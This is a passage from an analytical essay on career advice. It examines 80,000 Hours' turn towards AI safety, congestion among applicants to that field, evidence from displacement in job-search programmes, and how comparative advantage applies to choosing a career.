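This applies the marginal reply to advice instead of careers, and the answers can differ. The next graduate may do the most good in AI while the next hour of an adviser's time does more good elsewhere. For instance, the graduates best suited to AI might already know about it, while people suited to animal welfare have nobody to tell them where the good jobs are. But the adviser's next hour could also do more good on AI, if good guides to AI careers are scarcer than people who want to follow them. The staff thought that it would, saying that they were not yet covering AI well and that their website did not convey how urgent they believed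 the problem to be.

"Marginal" also suggests a small change, and this one was large. About 40% of the podcast's episodes over the previous two years had been about AI, and the staff planned to raise that to about 80% and stop publishing new articles on other subjects. An organisation that redirects this much of its work can't rely on an estimate of what the next article would do. It has to compare the whole old programme with the whole new one, including what readers lose when nobody updates the articles on other subjects.

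Another participant, Jakob Lohmar, argued that the movement needs at least one organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. A commenter called Jason replied that the same argument applies to AI, because the movement also needs an organisation that gives excellent advice on AI careers right now, and perhaps only 80,000 Hours could do so quickly. Jason concluded that the choice depends on which gap would do more harm over the next one to three years, and which one somebody else could fill more easily.

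I think this is the right way to frame the dispute, and it is itself marginal reasoning. The evidence on replacements was mixed. Jason pointed out that career advice is not a natural monopoly, and that Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already offered it. Critics answered that a small organisation could not soon reproduce 13 years of trust and search rankings. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community, wanted someone to offer advice across causes but said his organisation was not the right place for it at the time. He hoped Probably Good would take on much of the work.

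The harm a gap does depends on the purpose of 80,000 Hours. In *Towards Better EA Career Advice*, another forum discussion, the organisation's staff described two versions of what it could be. One would give general advice to a significant fraction of graduates, whether or not they suited its top priorities. The other would look for the scarcest skills in the most pressing problems, and would probably work with fewer people. The staff preferred the narrower version. Specialising in this way is easier to defend for a recruiter with a few hundred candidates than for the website to which university groups send students who have not yet chosen a problem. An organiser at the University of Chicago said that his group would probably stop sending students there.

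Some people thought greater openness was worth the loss. Nanda wrote that if the staff already had strong views about where their advice should lead, it was far better to say so than to only appear open.

### Whether the 2019 answer still worked after 2025

After the change, Todd could not have given quite the same answer as he did in 2019. But the staff still denied, as he had, that AI was right for everyone. When a reader explained that AI safety work would probably wreck their nerves, Koehler wrote that "we don’t blanket recommend it to everyone".

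By June 2026, the count of career paths supported the defence less than it had before. The menu on the 80,000 Hours website then listed eight "AI-focused career paths" beside eight "other top paths". Half is still far from all, but it is up from two of nine, although the lists were compiled on different bases and are not strictly comparable. The 2019 critic's complaint about indirect routes to AI also applies to the newer list, which includes operations management, journalism, earning to give and US electoral politics, all of which someone can do for the sake of AI. Only pandemic prevention and nuclear weapons are tied to a particular problem other than AI. No path on the list is specifically about global health, farm animals or climate change, although all three are still among the core problems.

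Old articles are also weak evidence of what the staff are doing now. In 2019 they could promise that AI would take up less of their future content, and say that they were compiling a longer list of promising areas. By 2025 they were planning the opposite. Fenwick was right that this continued a long trend, since the organisation had ranked AI first for years. But Todd's defence was that readers would find many other recommendations, and that defence weakens as those recommendations go out of date.

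The staff's decision to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI also makes premise 3 harder to check. To know that the next person would do the most good in AI, an adviser needs some idea of what that person could do elsewhere. Koehler came close to acknowledging this in a reply to another critic, who had called the 2025 change perhaps the clearest sign of the movement's turn towards AI. Koehler wanted to see more research comparing causes, and described a tension between staying open to changing one's mind and focusing on a chosen goal enough to achieve it.

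### What people hear

Even if every sentence on the 80,000 Hours website correctly gives marginal advice, readers may not take it that way. Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, describes a recurring argument in which people accuse 80,000 Hours of misleading them and the staff respond by pointing to articles that had already said the right thing. Ngo takes no strong view on who is right, but argues that "saying only true things is not sufficient for causing good outcomes", because people also pick up implicit recommendations from those around them.

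Ngo was writing mainly about jobs at effective altruist organisations, only some of which were AI jobs. The people who give out advice and money in the movement tend to work at these organisations. They are older and better connected, and they naturally speak well of their own work and their friends' work. Students who admire them want to stay in the same circle. Each organisation also wants as many applicants as possible, so it encourages people to apply. Newcomers see how many people apply and infer that the jobs are worth having. The extra applications make the jobs more selective and therefore more prestigious, which attracts more applicants, even if nobody says that everyone should apply.

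Ngo had a similar experience. While looking for work, he believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, but he could not recall any 80,000 Hours article that said so. He had got the idea mostly from other students. He also gives the example of earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate. It became uncool when it turned out to be less useful than people had thought, although none of the movement's leading thinkers had explicitly disparaged it. People had turned a claim that the next person should probably do something else into a general belief that earning to give was a poor option.

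Ngo admits that the essay contains many unsubstantiated claims, and the essay does not measure how often people misunderstand the advice. But it makes the charge that critics are confused look less damaging, because a critic who thinks 80,000 Hours is telling everyone to work on AI may be misreading the article while accurately reporting what students in their local group believe.

Ngo also uses marginal reasoning against the popular choice. Suppose the fifth-best applicant for a job at a large effective altruist funder goes to a leading think tank instead, and spreads the movement's ideas there. The funder loses only the difference between its fifth-best and sixth-best applicants, while the think tank gains someone it would not otherwise have had. Ngo thinks that people gloss over this comparison when a job is prestigious enough.

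He proposes that the movement deliberately counteract the social pull towards its own organisations, for example by giving more credit to people who donate or build careers elsewhere. He admits that this is hard while those organisations are trying to hire the best people, since some applicants should go straight to them.

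## When the same advice reaches thousands of people

Advising one graduate to work on AI safety affects one career, but an article with the same recommendation affects everyone who acts on it before its publisher revises it. The article therefore works as a policy whose effects depend on how many people follow it. The marginal reply considers only what one more person would add to a field. To judge a policy, we also need to know what the last person to follow it adds and what all its followers add together.

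Suppose that work on AI safety does more good than a reader's best alternative by some amount, a. Suppose too that this lead shrinks steadily as people join and reaches zero after 400 of them. If n people follow the advice, then:

lead left for the nth follower = a × (1 − n ÷ 400)

total gain from all n followers ≈ a × (n − n² ÷ 800)

The first follower adds almost the whole of a, while the 500th would have done more good elsewhere, by a quarter of a. But the 500 together still do 187.5a more good than if they had ignored the advice, which is close to the maximum of 200a, reached at 400 followers. The total gain falls to zero at 800 followers, and beyond that the group would have done more good without the advice. So showing that the advice is now wrong for the next reader doesn't show that it has done harm overall, which in this example takes more than 800 followers.

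An adviser who waits until 400 people have entered the field before stopping may stop too late, because people take time to retrain. If 200 people a year act on the advice and each needs two years to prepare, another 400 are still in training when the 400th enters the field. Unless some of them drop out, the total reaches 800 and the whole gain disappears. To stop in time, the adviser has to count the people in training as well as those already in the field.

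Readers of the same article can also compete with each other more directly, by applying for the same jobs. Economists have studied this problem in programmes that help unemployed people look for work.

### Experiments on helping many job seekers at once

An ordinary trial of job-search help gives it to a random half of a town's job seekers and compares them with the other half. If the helped half take jobs that the others would have got, the others do worse than they would have without the programme, and the trial overstates the benefit. To detect this, researchers also need towns where nobody gets help.

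Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, set up such a comparison in France. They sorted 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%). The programme served people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had typically been out of work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker and weekly meetings, and earned most of their fee only if the participant found a lasting job and kept it. About a third of those offered help enrolled.

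After eight months, the programme had produced 36 extra long-term jobs for every 1,000 participants, compared with areas that offered no help. A comparison within the areas that offered help would have overstated the gain as 57. For every 1,000 participants, those areas also had about 2,300 eligible people who did not take part, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a long-term job because of the programme. On these figures, more people lost out on a job than gained one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no overall effect. Within a year, the participants' advantage had also disappeared.

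The losses were concentrated in areas with high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008. Elsewhere the researchers found no significant displacement. They also could not show that displacement grew with the share of eligible people who received an offer, which is the pattern that matters most for widely read advice. But they had little chance of detecting it. Eligible people made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% affected less than a tenth of the competition for a typical job. The losses appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

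*Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, by Altmann, Glenny, Mahlstedt and Sebald in IZA World of Labor, summarises a Danish experiment that gives clearer evidence about scale. The researchers added personalised advice to Denmark's national website for unemployed people. Some users saw suitable vacancies, and others saw occupations they might not have considered. The researchers also varied the share of job seekers in each local labour market who received advice. Where fewer than half received it, it raised their earnings and working hours by more than 5%. Where more than three quarters received it, they earned and worked about as much as people who had received none. Data on job applications suggest that the advice changed which occupations people competed in.

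Displacement does not always cancel the benefit. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) studied 72 Swedish employment offices, a random half of which gave some newly unemployed clients extra meetings with a caseworker. Those clients left unemployment 4.6% faster than they otherwise would have, while other clients of the same offices left it 3.8% more slowly. The meetings worked mainly because caseworkers pointed people to suitable vacancies early. In a model of the whole labour market based on these results, extending the meetings to everybody still reduced the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Advertised vacancies also seemed to rise, which suggests that employers responded to having better applicants.

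### What carries over to career advice

The Danish website is the closest of these to what 80,000 Hours does, because adding a reader costs almost nothing and the advice steers people from one occupation towards another. In Denmark, the effect of the advice depended on the share of competing job seekers who had also received it. Although 80,000 Hours reaches a tiny share of the world's workers, it may well reach a large share of the people who apply for jobs in AI safety, because few people look for such a job before hearing someone make the case for it.

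The experiments measured jobs, hours and earnings, so it was no gain if one person took a job that would have gone to another. In AI safety, however, hiring a much better researcher in place of a good one might be the main benefit of attracting more applicants. Rejected AI safety applicants may also have less to lose than an unemployed person in France, because many can stay in their present jobs or return to them. But someone who leaves a good job to search gives up more.

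The amount of displacement also depends on whether employers create jobs when better applicants appear. Crépon and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the number of jobs is fixed, so job-search help only changes who gets them. In the other, employers create enough new jobs for everyone who becomes better at searching. AI safety can be nearer to either extreme at different times. If a large donor funds a dozen new organisations, newcomers may find jobs without displacing anyone. If budgets stay the same and managers have no time to supervise more staff, a second thousand applicants mostly compete with the first. The experiments therefore give good reason to take congestion seriously, but an adviser can't use a percentage from Denmark or France to work out how much of it there is in AI safety.

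### A model of people changing careers

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models this congestion in AI safety itself. It begins with Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives $18,000 a year to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months unpaid applying for AI safety jobs. If she fails, she loses $25,000 and goes back to her old work.

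Alice should try if the value of the offers she can expect exceeds the cost of searching. This gives a break-even chance of success for each application:

break-even chance = yearly cost of searching × discount rate ÷ (applications per year × yearly gain from the new job)

The yearly gain is the difference between the new job and the old one, counting her pay, her donations and the value she places on the good her work does. The discount rate is how much less she values each year than the one before it, for instance because she expects advanced AI soon.

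For example, suppose the new job would be worth $20,000 a year more to Alice than the old one. With a discount rate of one third a year, that comes to $60,000 in total. Searching costs her $50,000 a year, so she needs to expect at least five sixths of an offer per year of searching. If she can make 24 applications a year, each needs about a 3.5% chance of success. Her chance of getting at least one offer in six months is then about 34%. So it can be reasonable for her to try even though about two in three such searches fail, and an adviser who encourages her is not necessarily misleading her.

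The break-even chance doesn't depend on how long Alice searches. If one month of searching is worth the cost, so are six, and more savings only let her risk more. But 24 applications usually give her fewer than 24 independent chances, because whatever leads one employer to reject her may lead others to do the same. She also doesn't know her chance of success, which depends on how many other people apply and how good they are.

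### The best number of applicants

The field's interest differs from Alice's. The post assumes that each year has a fixed number of jobs, that applicants differ in how much good they would do, and that employers always hire the best of them. An extra applicant then helps only by being better than someone who would otherwise have been hired. But people who search unsuccessfully stop doing good in the meantime, and in Alice's case charities lose $9,000 in donations over six months. The post excludes her lost pay from this calculation, treating it as a private loss.

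How much extra applicants help depends on how ability varies. Suppose first that it follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Most people are fairly ordinary, some are several times better than average, and almost nobody is twenty times better. Let the average applicant be worth 1 unit of good, and let 100 people apply for 10 jobs. For this distribution, the expected ability of the people who get the jobs is:

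average hire = 1 + (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/100) ≈ 3.26

So the ten people hired are, on average, more than three times as good as the average applicant. With only 99 applicants, the sum would end at 1/99, so the hundredth applicant raises the average of those hired by 1/100. Across ten jobs, that adds 0.1 units of good. An applicant who knows nothing about their own rank has a 10% chance of getting a job, so one who does get a job adds an average of 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 unit.

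Successful applicants do 3.26 units of good on average but make a difference of only 1, because if one of them had not applied, the eleventh-best person would have got a job and done about 2.26 units. The difference stays at 1 however many people apply. More applicants raise the standard of the winners and the runner-up equally, because in an exponential distribution the people above any bar exceed it by the same amount on average.

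This affects how many people should apply. Suppose that each attempt uses up 0.05 units of good, and that people don't know how able they are when they decide whether to apply. With 10 jobs, the 200th applicant adds 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 units, which equals the loss, so 200 is the best number. Applicants who bear that loss themselves and count only the good they would add would also stop at 200. But if they count everything a successful applicant does in the job, about 1,140 will apply. The attempts will then use up about as much good as the ten people hired do, roughly 57 units.

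So if advice describes how much good people do in AI safety jobs but leaves readers to work out how much of it would have happened anyway, several times too many people could apply. The model suggests that readers should subtract what would have happened anyway from the good done in a sought-after AI safety job, as 80,000 Hours does for doctors.

### When a few people are far better than the rest

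The results change if ability has a heavy tail. The post uses a Fréchet distribution for this case, but this section uses a Pareto distribution, which is similar and makes the arithmetic easier. In the Pareto distribution used here, people with at least 10 units of ability are a quarter as common as people with at least 5. In the exponential distribution, which has the same average of 1, they are about 1/150 as common.

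| Applicants for 10 jobs | Thin tail: average hire | Thin tail: added by a successful applicant | Heavy tail: average hire | Heavy tail: added by a successful applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.26 | 1.00 | 3.13 | 1.56 |
| 200 | 3.95 | 1.00 | 4.42 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 5.56 | 1.00 | 9.88 | 4.94 |

With 100 applicants, the average hire is about equally good in the two cases. As more people apply, much better candidates soon stop appearing in the thin-tailed crowd but keep appearing in the heavy-tailed one. If 1,000 people from the heavy-tailed crowd apply for the ten jobs, somebody who gets one is likely to be far better than the person they displaced. If each attempt still uses up 0.05 units, the best number of applicants is about 975, compared with 200 in the thin-tailed case. Halving that amount raises these numbers to about 3,900 and 400.

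Nobody has measured which case better describes AI safety. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* concludes that advisers therefore can't tell whether a high failure rate is healthy or wasteful. Its author suspects that the field is oversubscribed and thinks that people like Alice should usually donate instead, unless they have good evidence that the tail is heavy and that they may be in it.

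The post argues that far too many people can apply even when applicants count only what they would add. In one heavy-tailed example, more than ten times the best number apply. This result looks much weaker than the rest of the model. It comes from comparing a private cost of about $690 per application with the $18,000 a year that charities lose while Alice searches, and from treating her chance of success on one application as her chance over the whole search, which includes many applications. Over six months, Alice loses $25,000 and charities lose $9,000. If she values the good she does as highly as her own money, those figures give her a reason to stop searching sooner than is best for the field. Overcrowding is more likely to come from people who count the job's whole value or overestimate their chances.

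The model also assumes that employers recognise the best applicants. If they chose at random, a larger pool would not lead to better hires, and every applicant beyond the tenth would be wasted. Real employers fall between these extremes. Commenters on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that many positions favour start-up experience even though people can gain the same skills elsewhere, and that recruiters in the field often lack specialist training. If they are right, a heavy tail of ability is a weaker reason to search widely, because employers will miss some of the exceptional people who apply.

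### How large the field is

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on other work. In 2022 the same author had counted 300 on technical research and 100 on other work. The field grew by about 40% a year, or roughly 230 people a year on average. Another year of 40% growth would have brought it to about 1,500 people in 2026.

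Very few readers need to act on an article to make a difference to numbers like these. If one in 10,000 of 80,000 Hours' four million yearly readers started applying for jobs in AI safety, that would be 400 new applicants a year, which is more than the field's average yearly growth. (People also leave, so there are more openings than the growth figure suggests.)

Good figures on applicants are much harder to find. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a person trying to enter the field regretted not having started sooner. The writer wanted more people to work on the problem, but admitted also thinking "Oh, great. More competition." A count of applications could overstate the number of people competing, because one person can send many. If employers received 400 applications for every place and each applicant sent 24, there would be about 17 applicants per place.

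A high rejection rate also doesn't show that a field has enough people, because employers may prefer leaving a job empty to hiring someone below a certain standard. If employers in the thin-tailed example, with 100 applicants for 10 jobs, refuse anyone worth less than 4 units, fewer than two applicants will qualify on average. The employers will reject about 98 people and still have about eight jobs to fill. An applicant who qualifies displaces nobody, and so adds about 5 units of good instead of 1, minus the good the employer could otherwise have done with the salary.

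This may be why organisations tell 80,000 Hours they are short of people while applicants say they can't get in. To find out whether the field is crowded, an adviser would need to know how many jobs stay open for lack of a good enough applicant, and how much better the person hired usually is than the runner-up. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* recommends that employers publish the number of applicants, interviews and offers for each type of role and level of seniority, and tell rejected applicants roughly where they ranked. These figures would help, but only employers can judge how the runner-up compared with the person hired.

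### Whether the scale of the advice is a problem

Defenders can rightly reply that most readers ignore career advice, so four million people won't change jobs. But a low response rate protects a large field such as medicine from an influx of readers much better than it protects a small one. The speaker biography on the Super Data Science Podcast's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* says that 80,000 Hours has led thousands of people to change career path. That is a large number compared with a field of 1,100 people, even though the changes happened over more than a decade and many of those people went into other fields.

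Defenders can also point out that advisers update their advice. 80,000 Hours has revised its recommendations several times, and its staff speak to many people individually, so they can encourage one person to apply and suggest that another wait. They could also steer readers towards the jobs that are hardest to fill. This makes it less likely that 800 people will follow advice meant for 400. But the staff have to notice in time that too many people are following the advice, and even after they change it, old articles and the advice of friends keep circulating. They would need to track how many readers apply, how many succeed and how good the alternatives were for those who failed. The forum post suggests that advisers publish forecasts of how candidates will do and then check them against the results, as weather forecasters do.

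A different answer is that the field is far too small for its task. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared the 21% yearly growth in technical safety staff with the growth of the companies building AI. OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the commenter guessed that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, the problem may be growing faster than the number of people working on it, and the lead in this section's first example might last for many thousands of newcomers instead of 400.

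This is a strong reply to the claim that too many people want to work on AI safety, but it is less helpful to someone who can't find a job there. The problem might need 10,000 people while employers have the money and managers for only 1,500. Until that changes, the next applicant competes for one of the 1,500 jobs, however urgent the problem is. The field is then short of people who can create jobs, for instance by starting an organisation, raising money or managing new staff. Alice might also do more by persuading her present employer to take AI safety seriously. The career-pivot model covers only applications to existing organisations, so it gives little reason to reject advice to do any of these things.

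High stakes can also justify many failed attempts. Suppose the average applicant would do $1 million worth of good if hired, and each failed attempt costs charities $9,000, as Alice's would. Even with a thin tail, the best number of applicants is about 111 per job. Defenders who believe the stakes are that high can accept a lot of congestion without changing their advice. But their argument then depends entirely on the estimate of the stakes, and such estimates are fragile. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* concluded that a career in AI safety has a very high impact even on sceptical assumptions. Its author later could not say where one of the figures had come from, and warned that others were probably wrong too.

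The heavy tail gives defenders a more practical argument. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* argues that because careers differ so much in impact, people should list the things they might be good at and try them in order of potential, highest first. It ranks technical AI safety research first. Most people who follow this method will find that they are not exceptional researchers and move on to the next item on their list. The few who are exceptional might never have found out otherwise.

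In the model, this works best when people give up little by trying, because with a heavy tail, halving what each applicant gives up quadruples the best number of applicants. A student who spends a summer on a research project gives up little and learns something useful even if it goes badly. Alice could apply for a few jobs before she resigns, or ask a funder for a grant to cover the transition and take a refusal as a warning. An adviser can therefore reasonably urge thousands of people to find out whether they are suited to AI safety, while urging far fewer to leave a good job for it. Those who try must also be willing to stop when the results are poor, which is hard for people who have heard for years that AI safety is the most important work there is.

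## What comparative advantage means in choosing a career

Unlike the marginal reply, the comparative-advantage reply only makes sense if people differ in what they are good at. The term "comparative advantage" comes from international trade theory, where it has an exact meaning. 80,000 Hours uses it in a slightly different sense, and someone choosing a career could reach a different answer depending on which sense they apply.

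### Cloth, wine, shoes and hats

The economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), supposes that England needs 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. On the usual reading, Portugal is better at making both, which economists call an absolute advantage. Ricardo argues that Portugal should still make wine and buy its cloth from England.

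The reason is opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by making one thing instead of another. The men who make the cloth could have made wine:

England: one unit of cloth costs 100 ÷ 120 = 0.83 units of wine

Portugal: one unit of cloth costs 90 ÷ 80 = 1.13 units of wine

England gives up less wine than Portugal does to make a unit of cloth, so England has a comparative advantage in cloth and Portugal has one in wine. If each country makes one unit of each good, they make two units of cloth and two of wine in total. If the same workers specialise, with England making only cloth and Portugal only wine, they make 2.2 units of cloth and about 2.1 of wine.

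Ricardo adds that this depends on capital and workers mostly staying at home. If they moved freely, it would be best to make both goods in Portugal. People are like countries in this respect, because a brilliant researcher can't apply her own skill to a mediocre colleague's working hours, so it still matters how the colleague spends them.

In a footnote to the chapter *On Foreign Trade*, Ricardo applies comparative advantage to individuals. One man is better than another at making both hats and shoes, by 20% for hats and by a third for shoes. Ricardo concludes that the better man should make only shoes and the other only hats. Suppose the slower man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes a week, and the faster man 18 hats or 20 pairs. For each hat he makes, the slower man gives up one pair of shoes, while the faster man gives up 1.11 pairs. The slower man therefore has the comparative advantage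 in hats, although the faster man makes them more quickly.

A person's comparative advantage is defined only relative to a particular group of people. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* gives the example of a talented programmer with some ability as a manager. Compared with most people, her comparative advantage is in programming, but among the other programmers at her company it may be in management.

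### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* applies the idea to people who want to do good. Todd, its main author, imagines two people who could each do research or outreach, and gives the units of impact they would have in each role:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both, both should work there, and together they do 11 units of good. Todd calls outreach their single-player advantage, meaning the job in which each would have the most impact if they ignored the possibility of coordinating.

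Now suppose that each role has only one useful post, so a second person in it adds nothing. The pair have two sensible options:

Carlie in outreach, Dave in research: 7 + 1 = 8

Carlie in research, Dave in outreach: 2 + 4 = 6

Dave should therefore do research, even though he is much better at outreach than at research and Carlie is a better researcher than he is. She would give up 5 units by moving from outreach to research, while he would give up only 3. Todd concludes that Dave has a comparative advantage in research.

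By Ricardo's test, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research because her opportunity cost is lower. She gives up 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up 4.

Todd's recommendation is still correct for this example, because 8 is more than 6. But he has changed the meaning of comparative advantage to the job that has the highest impact once people take the possibility of coordination into account. On that definition, Dave's comparative advantage is whatever job the best allocation gives him, so he can't use it to work out what the best allocation is.

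Personal fit adds to the confusion. Todd says that Dave has better personal fit with outreach because he is 57% as productive as Carlie there and only 50% as productive in research. With only two people to compare, this is the test Ricardo applied to the shoemakers, so what Todd calls Dave's personal fit is what an economist would call his comparative advantage. The two differ in a larger group, because personal fit compares someone with the people who usually take a job, and those people may have no interest in the other jobs the person is considering.

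Todd later suggests a "very rough" formula that keeps both ideas:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Career capital is the skills, connections and reputation that someone gains from a job and can use later. Relative fit is how good someone would be at the job compared with other members of their community. The formula doesn't explain why Dave should do research, since he fits outreach better on both measures and outreach is the higher-impact role. The formula gives the right answer only if he counts the impact of a second outreach worker as zero, which requires him to know that Carlie will take the first post.

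### When to compare ratios and when to compare differences

Economists have a separate theory for jobs that take one person each. James Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, gives an example in which two firms can each employ one worker. The first worker would produce 1 unit at Firm 1 and 9 at Firm 2, and the second would produce 2 and 11. The first worker has the comparative advantage at Firm 2, since 9 ÷ 1 is more than 11 ÷ 2. Yet total output is 12 units if the second worker goes to Firm 2 and only 11 if the first does, because moving the first worker there would gain 8 units but moving the second to Firm 1 would lose 9. Heckman concludes that neither absolute nor comparative advantage decides such cases, and that the general principle is opportunity cost. Here that means what the group gives up by filling a post with one person instead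 of another.

Ratios are the right test when the number of people in each job can change. An organisation with many Carlies in outreach and many Daves in research could move one Carlie into research and two Daves into outreach. Research output would stay the same, because one Carlie does as much research as two Daves, while outreach would lose 7 units and gain 8. The organisation could repeat this swap until it ran out of Carlies in outreach or Daves in research. Each swap would help, however much the organisation valued research compared with outreach.

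This argument works only if each additional worker of a given type produces as much as the last. Costinot and Vogel (2014) make the same assumption in the trade models they survey in *Beyond Ricardo*, and explain that this is why relative productivity determines who does what. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013) distinguish these "sorting" models, in which only workers are in limited supply, from "matching" models, in which posts are limited too.

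If each role has only one post, two people like Dave can't replace Carlie. Carlie and Dave can only swap roles, which adds 1 unit of research and removes 3 units of outreach. Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how the two kinds of work combine. It isn't worthwhile in Todd's table, where a unit of research is worth the same as a unit of outreach.

But suppose that research is useless unless somebody tells people about it, and outreach is useless without research to talk about. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the two outputs instead of adding them:

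Carlie in outreach, Dave in research: 7 × 1 = 7

Carlie in research, Dave in outreach: 2 × 4 = 8

Carlie should now do the research, because swapping roles doubles the research and cuts outreach by only 43%. When the two outputs are multiplied together, the result depends on the proportional change in each, so the ratio test works even with one post per role.

Todd tries multiplication in an appendix and reports that the example still works, with Dave in research. However, the table in the appendix gives Dave 3 units in outreach instead of 4. A unit of research then costs him 3 units of outreach, which is less than Carlie's 3.5, so he has the comparative advantage in research by Ricardo's test as well. The change hides the disagreement between the two tests. With the original figure, the multiplied version gives the opposite result:

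| Dave's outreach | How the outputs combine | Carlie in outreach, Dave in research | Carlie in research, Dave in outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Added | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | Square roots added | 3.65 | 3.41 |
| 4 | Multiplied | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Added | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | Square roots added | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| 3 | Multiplied | 7 | 6 |

The square roots are one of Todd's ways of making returns diminish gradually, and they don't reverse the result at either figure.

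Trade theory has a version of the multiplication rule. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the economist Jones showed in 1961 that an efficient assignment of countries to goods maximises the sum of the logarithms of their productivities. This is the same as maximising the product of the productivities, so the rule would also put Carlie in research.

Comparing differences also requires a common unit. Todd's other main example uses the same two names with new figures. In it, 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave can either do direct work or earn money to pay for it. Each Carlie can do 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and each Dave can do 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who do 90 units of good. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who do only 60 units in total.

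Since dollars can't be subtracted from units of direct work, we compare ratios instead. A Carlie gives up 0.75 units of direct work for each dollar she donates, and a Dave gives up 0.5. So the Daves should donate, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much. In this example, Todd and Ricardo agree.

Someone choosing a real job rarely knows which case they are in. A charity may have one research vacancy today and be able to create three next year. It may also depend so heavily on good research that a weak researcher would waste everyone else's work. If so, adding up each candidate's separate impact will understate how much it matters who does the research.

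### When the idea changes what someone should do

Todd gives three conditions under which people should expect their comparative advantage, in his sense, to differ from their single-player advantage. One is that returns to a role diminish or that roles complement each other. A research group might need an economist, a biologist and a psychologist, and get much less from a second economist. People who organise events need somebody to publicise them. If returns increased and the roles didn't depend on each other, there might be no reason to spread out across roles. For example, when Todd squares the total output of each role and adds the results, Carlie and Dave do best by both working in outreach.

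Other people also have to be responsive, meaning they change their plans when one person does. Suppose Dave will do outreach whatever Carlie chooses, and the employer will keep him in the post. Carlie then adds 2 units in research and nothing in outreach, so she should do research, even though the best allocation would have put her in outreach. If the employer would replace Dave with Carlie, she would add 7 − 4 = 3 units in outreach even if he then did nothing, so outreach would be the better choice.

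Todd says responsiveness depends on how well information about what is needed spreads, whether people act on it, and how much they agree about what is best. Markets solve much of this problem with prices. If England has a comparative advantage in cloth, its merchants make more money from cloth, even if they know nothing about comparative advantage. Wages don't guide people towards doing good in the same way. Todd thought that the effective altruism community was responsive to some degree, at least over time, but how well it sorts people is a separate question.

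The last condition is a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills the group needs. If half the jobs are in research and half in operations, and the people's strengths are split the same way, everyone can do what they are best at. If instead 70% of the people are best at research, some of them should probably do operations.

Todd admits in a footnote that this can happen even when everyone has identical skills. Two people who would each have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach should split the two posts, for a total of 9. Neither has a comparative advantage over the other in Ricardo's sense, so it doesn't matter which of them does the research, as long as one does. A group can therefore have a good reason to spread across roles even when nobody is relatively better suited to any of them.

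80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* defines single-player thinking a little differently, as choosing the best action on the assumption that everyone else's actions stay the same. This assumption is reasonable when others won't respond, for example when a donor knows that the other donors to a cause give for emotional reasons and will ignore what anyone else does. When people do respond, the article recommends a portfolio approach, which starts from the best allocation for the whole group.

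The two definitions differ when somebody already has a job. Carlie picks outreach if she ignores Dave, but research if she takes his job in outreach as fixed. The second kind of reasoning is more useful, and people who give the marginal reply also recommend it. It goes wrong only if Dave would have moved to make room for her.

### Todd and Matt

Todd faced a choice like this in the early days of 80,000 Hours. He and his friend Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and fund it, along with other new projects in the community. The organisation needed only one chief executive, and a well-funded one would achieve more than two staff with little money or two donors with fewer good places to give.

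Todd and Matt compared themselves and judged that Todd would be better at running 80,000 Hours and Matt would earn more. Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. Todd thinks this was right even though earning to give might have been his own single-player advantage. He says they also considered which job each would enjoy and what skills it would give them.

This case was easy because Todd and Matt were each better than the other at one of the two jobs, so comparing ratios and comparing differences lead to the same assignment. They also knew each other, had the same two options and could agree on a plan. Todd acknowledges that most choices involve more people. If one person takes a job, a second may take another job that a third would otherwise have had, and the first person may never learn who the others are.

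### Large groups

Todd wasn't sure that comparative advantage matters much in a large population, because returns diminish only slightly with each additional person. When Carlie takes the only post in outreach, the value of a second outreach worker falls from 4 units to zero. But one more person joining a field of a thousand hardly changes what the next person would contribute, so nobody has much reason to move in response.

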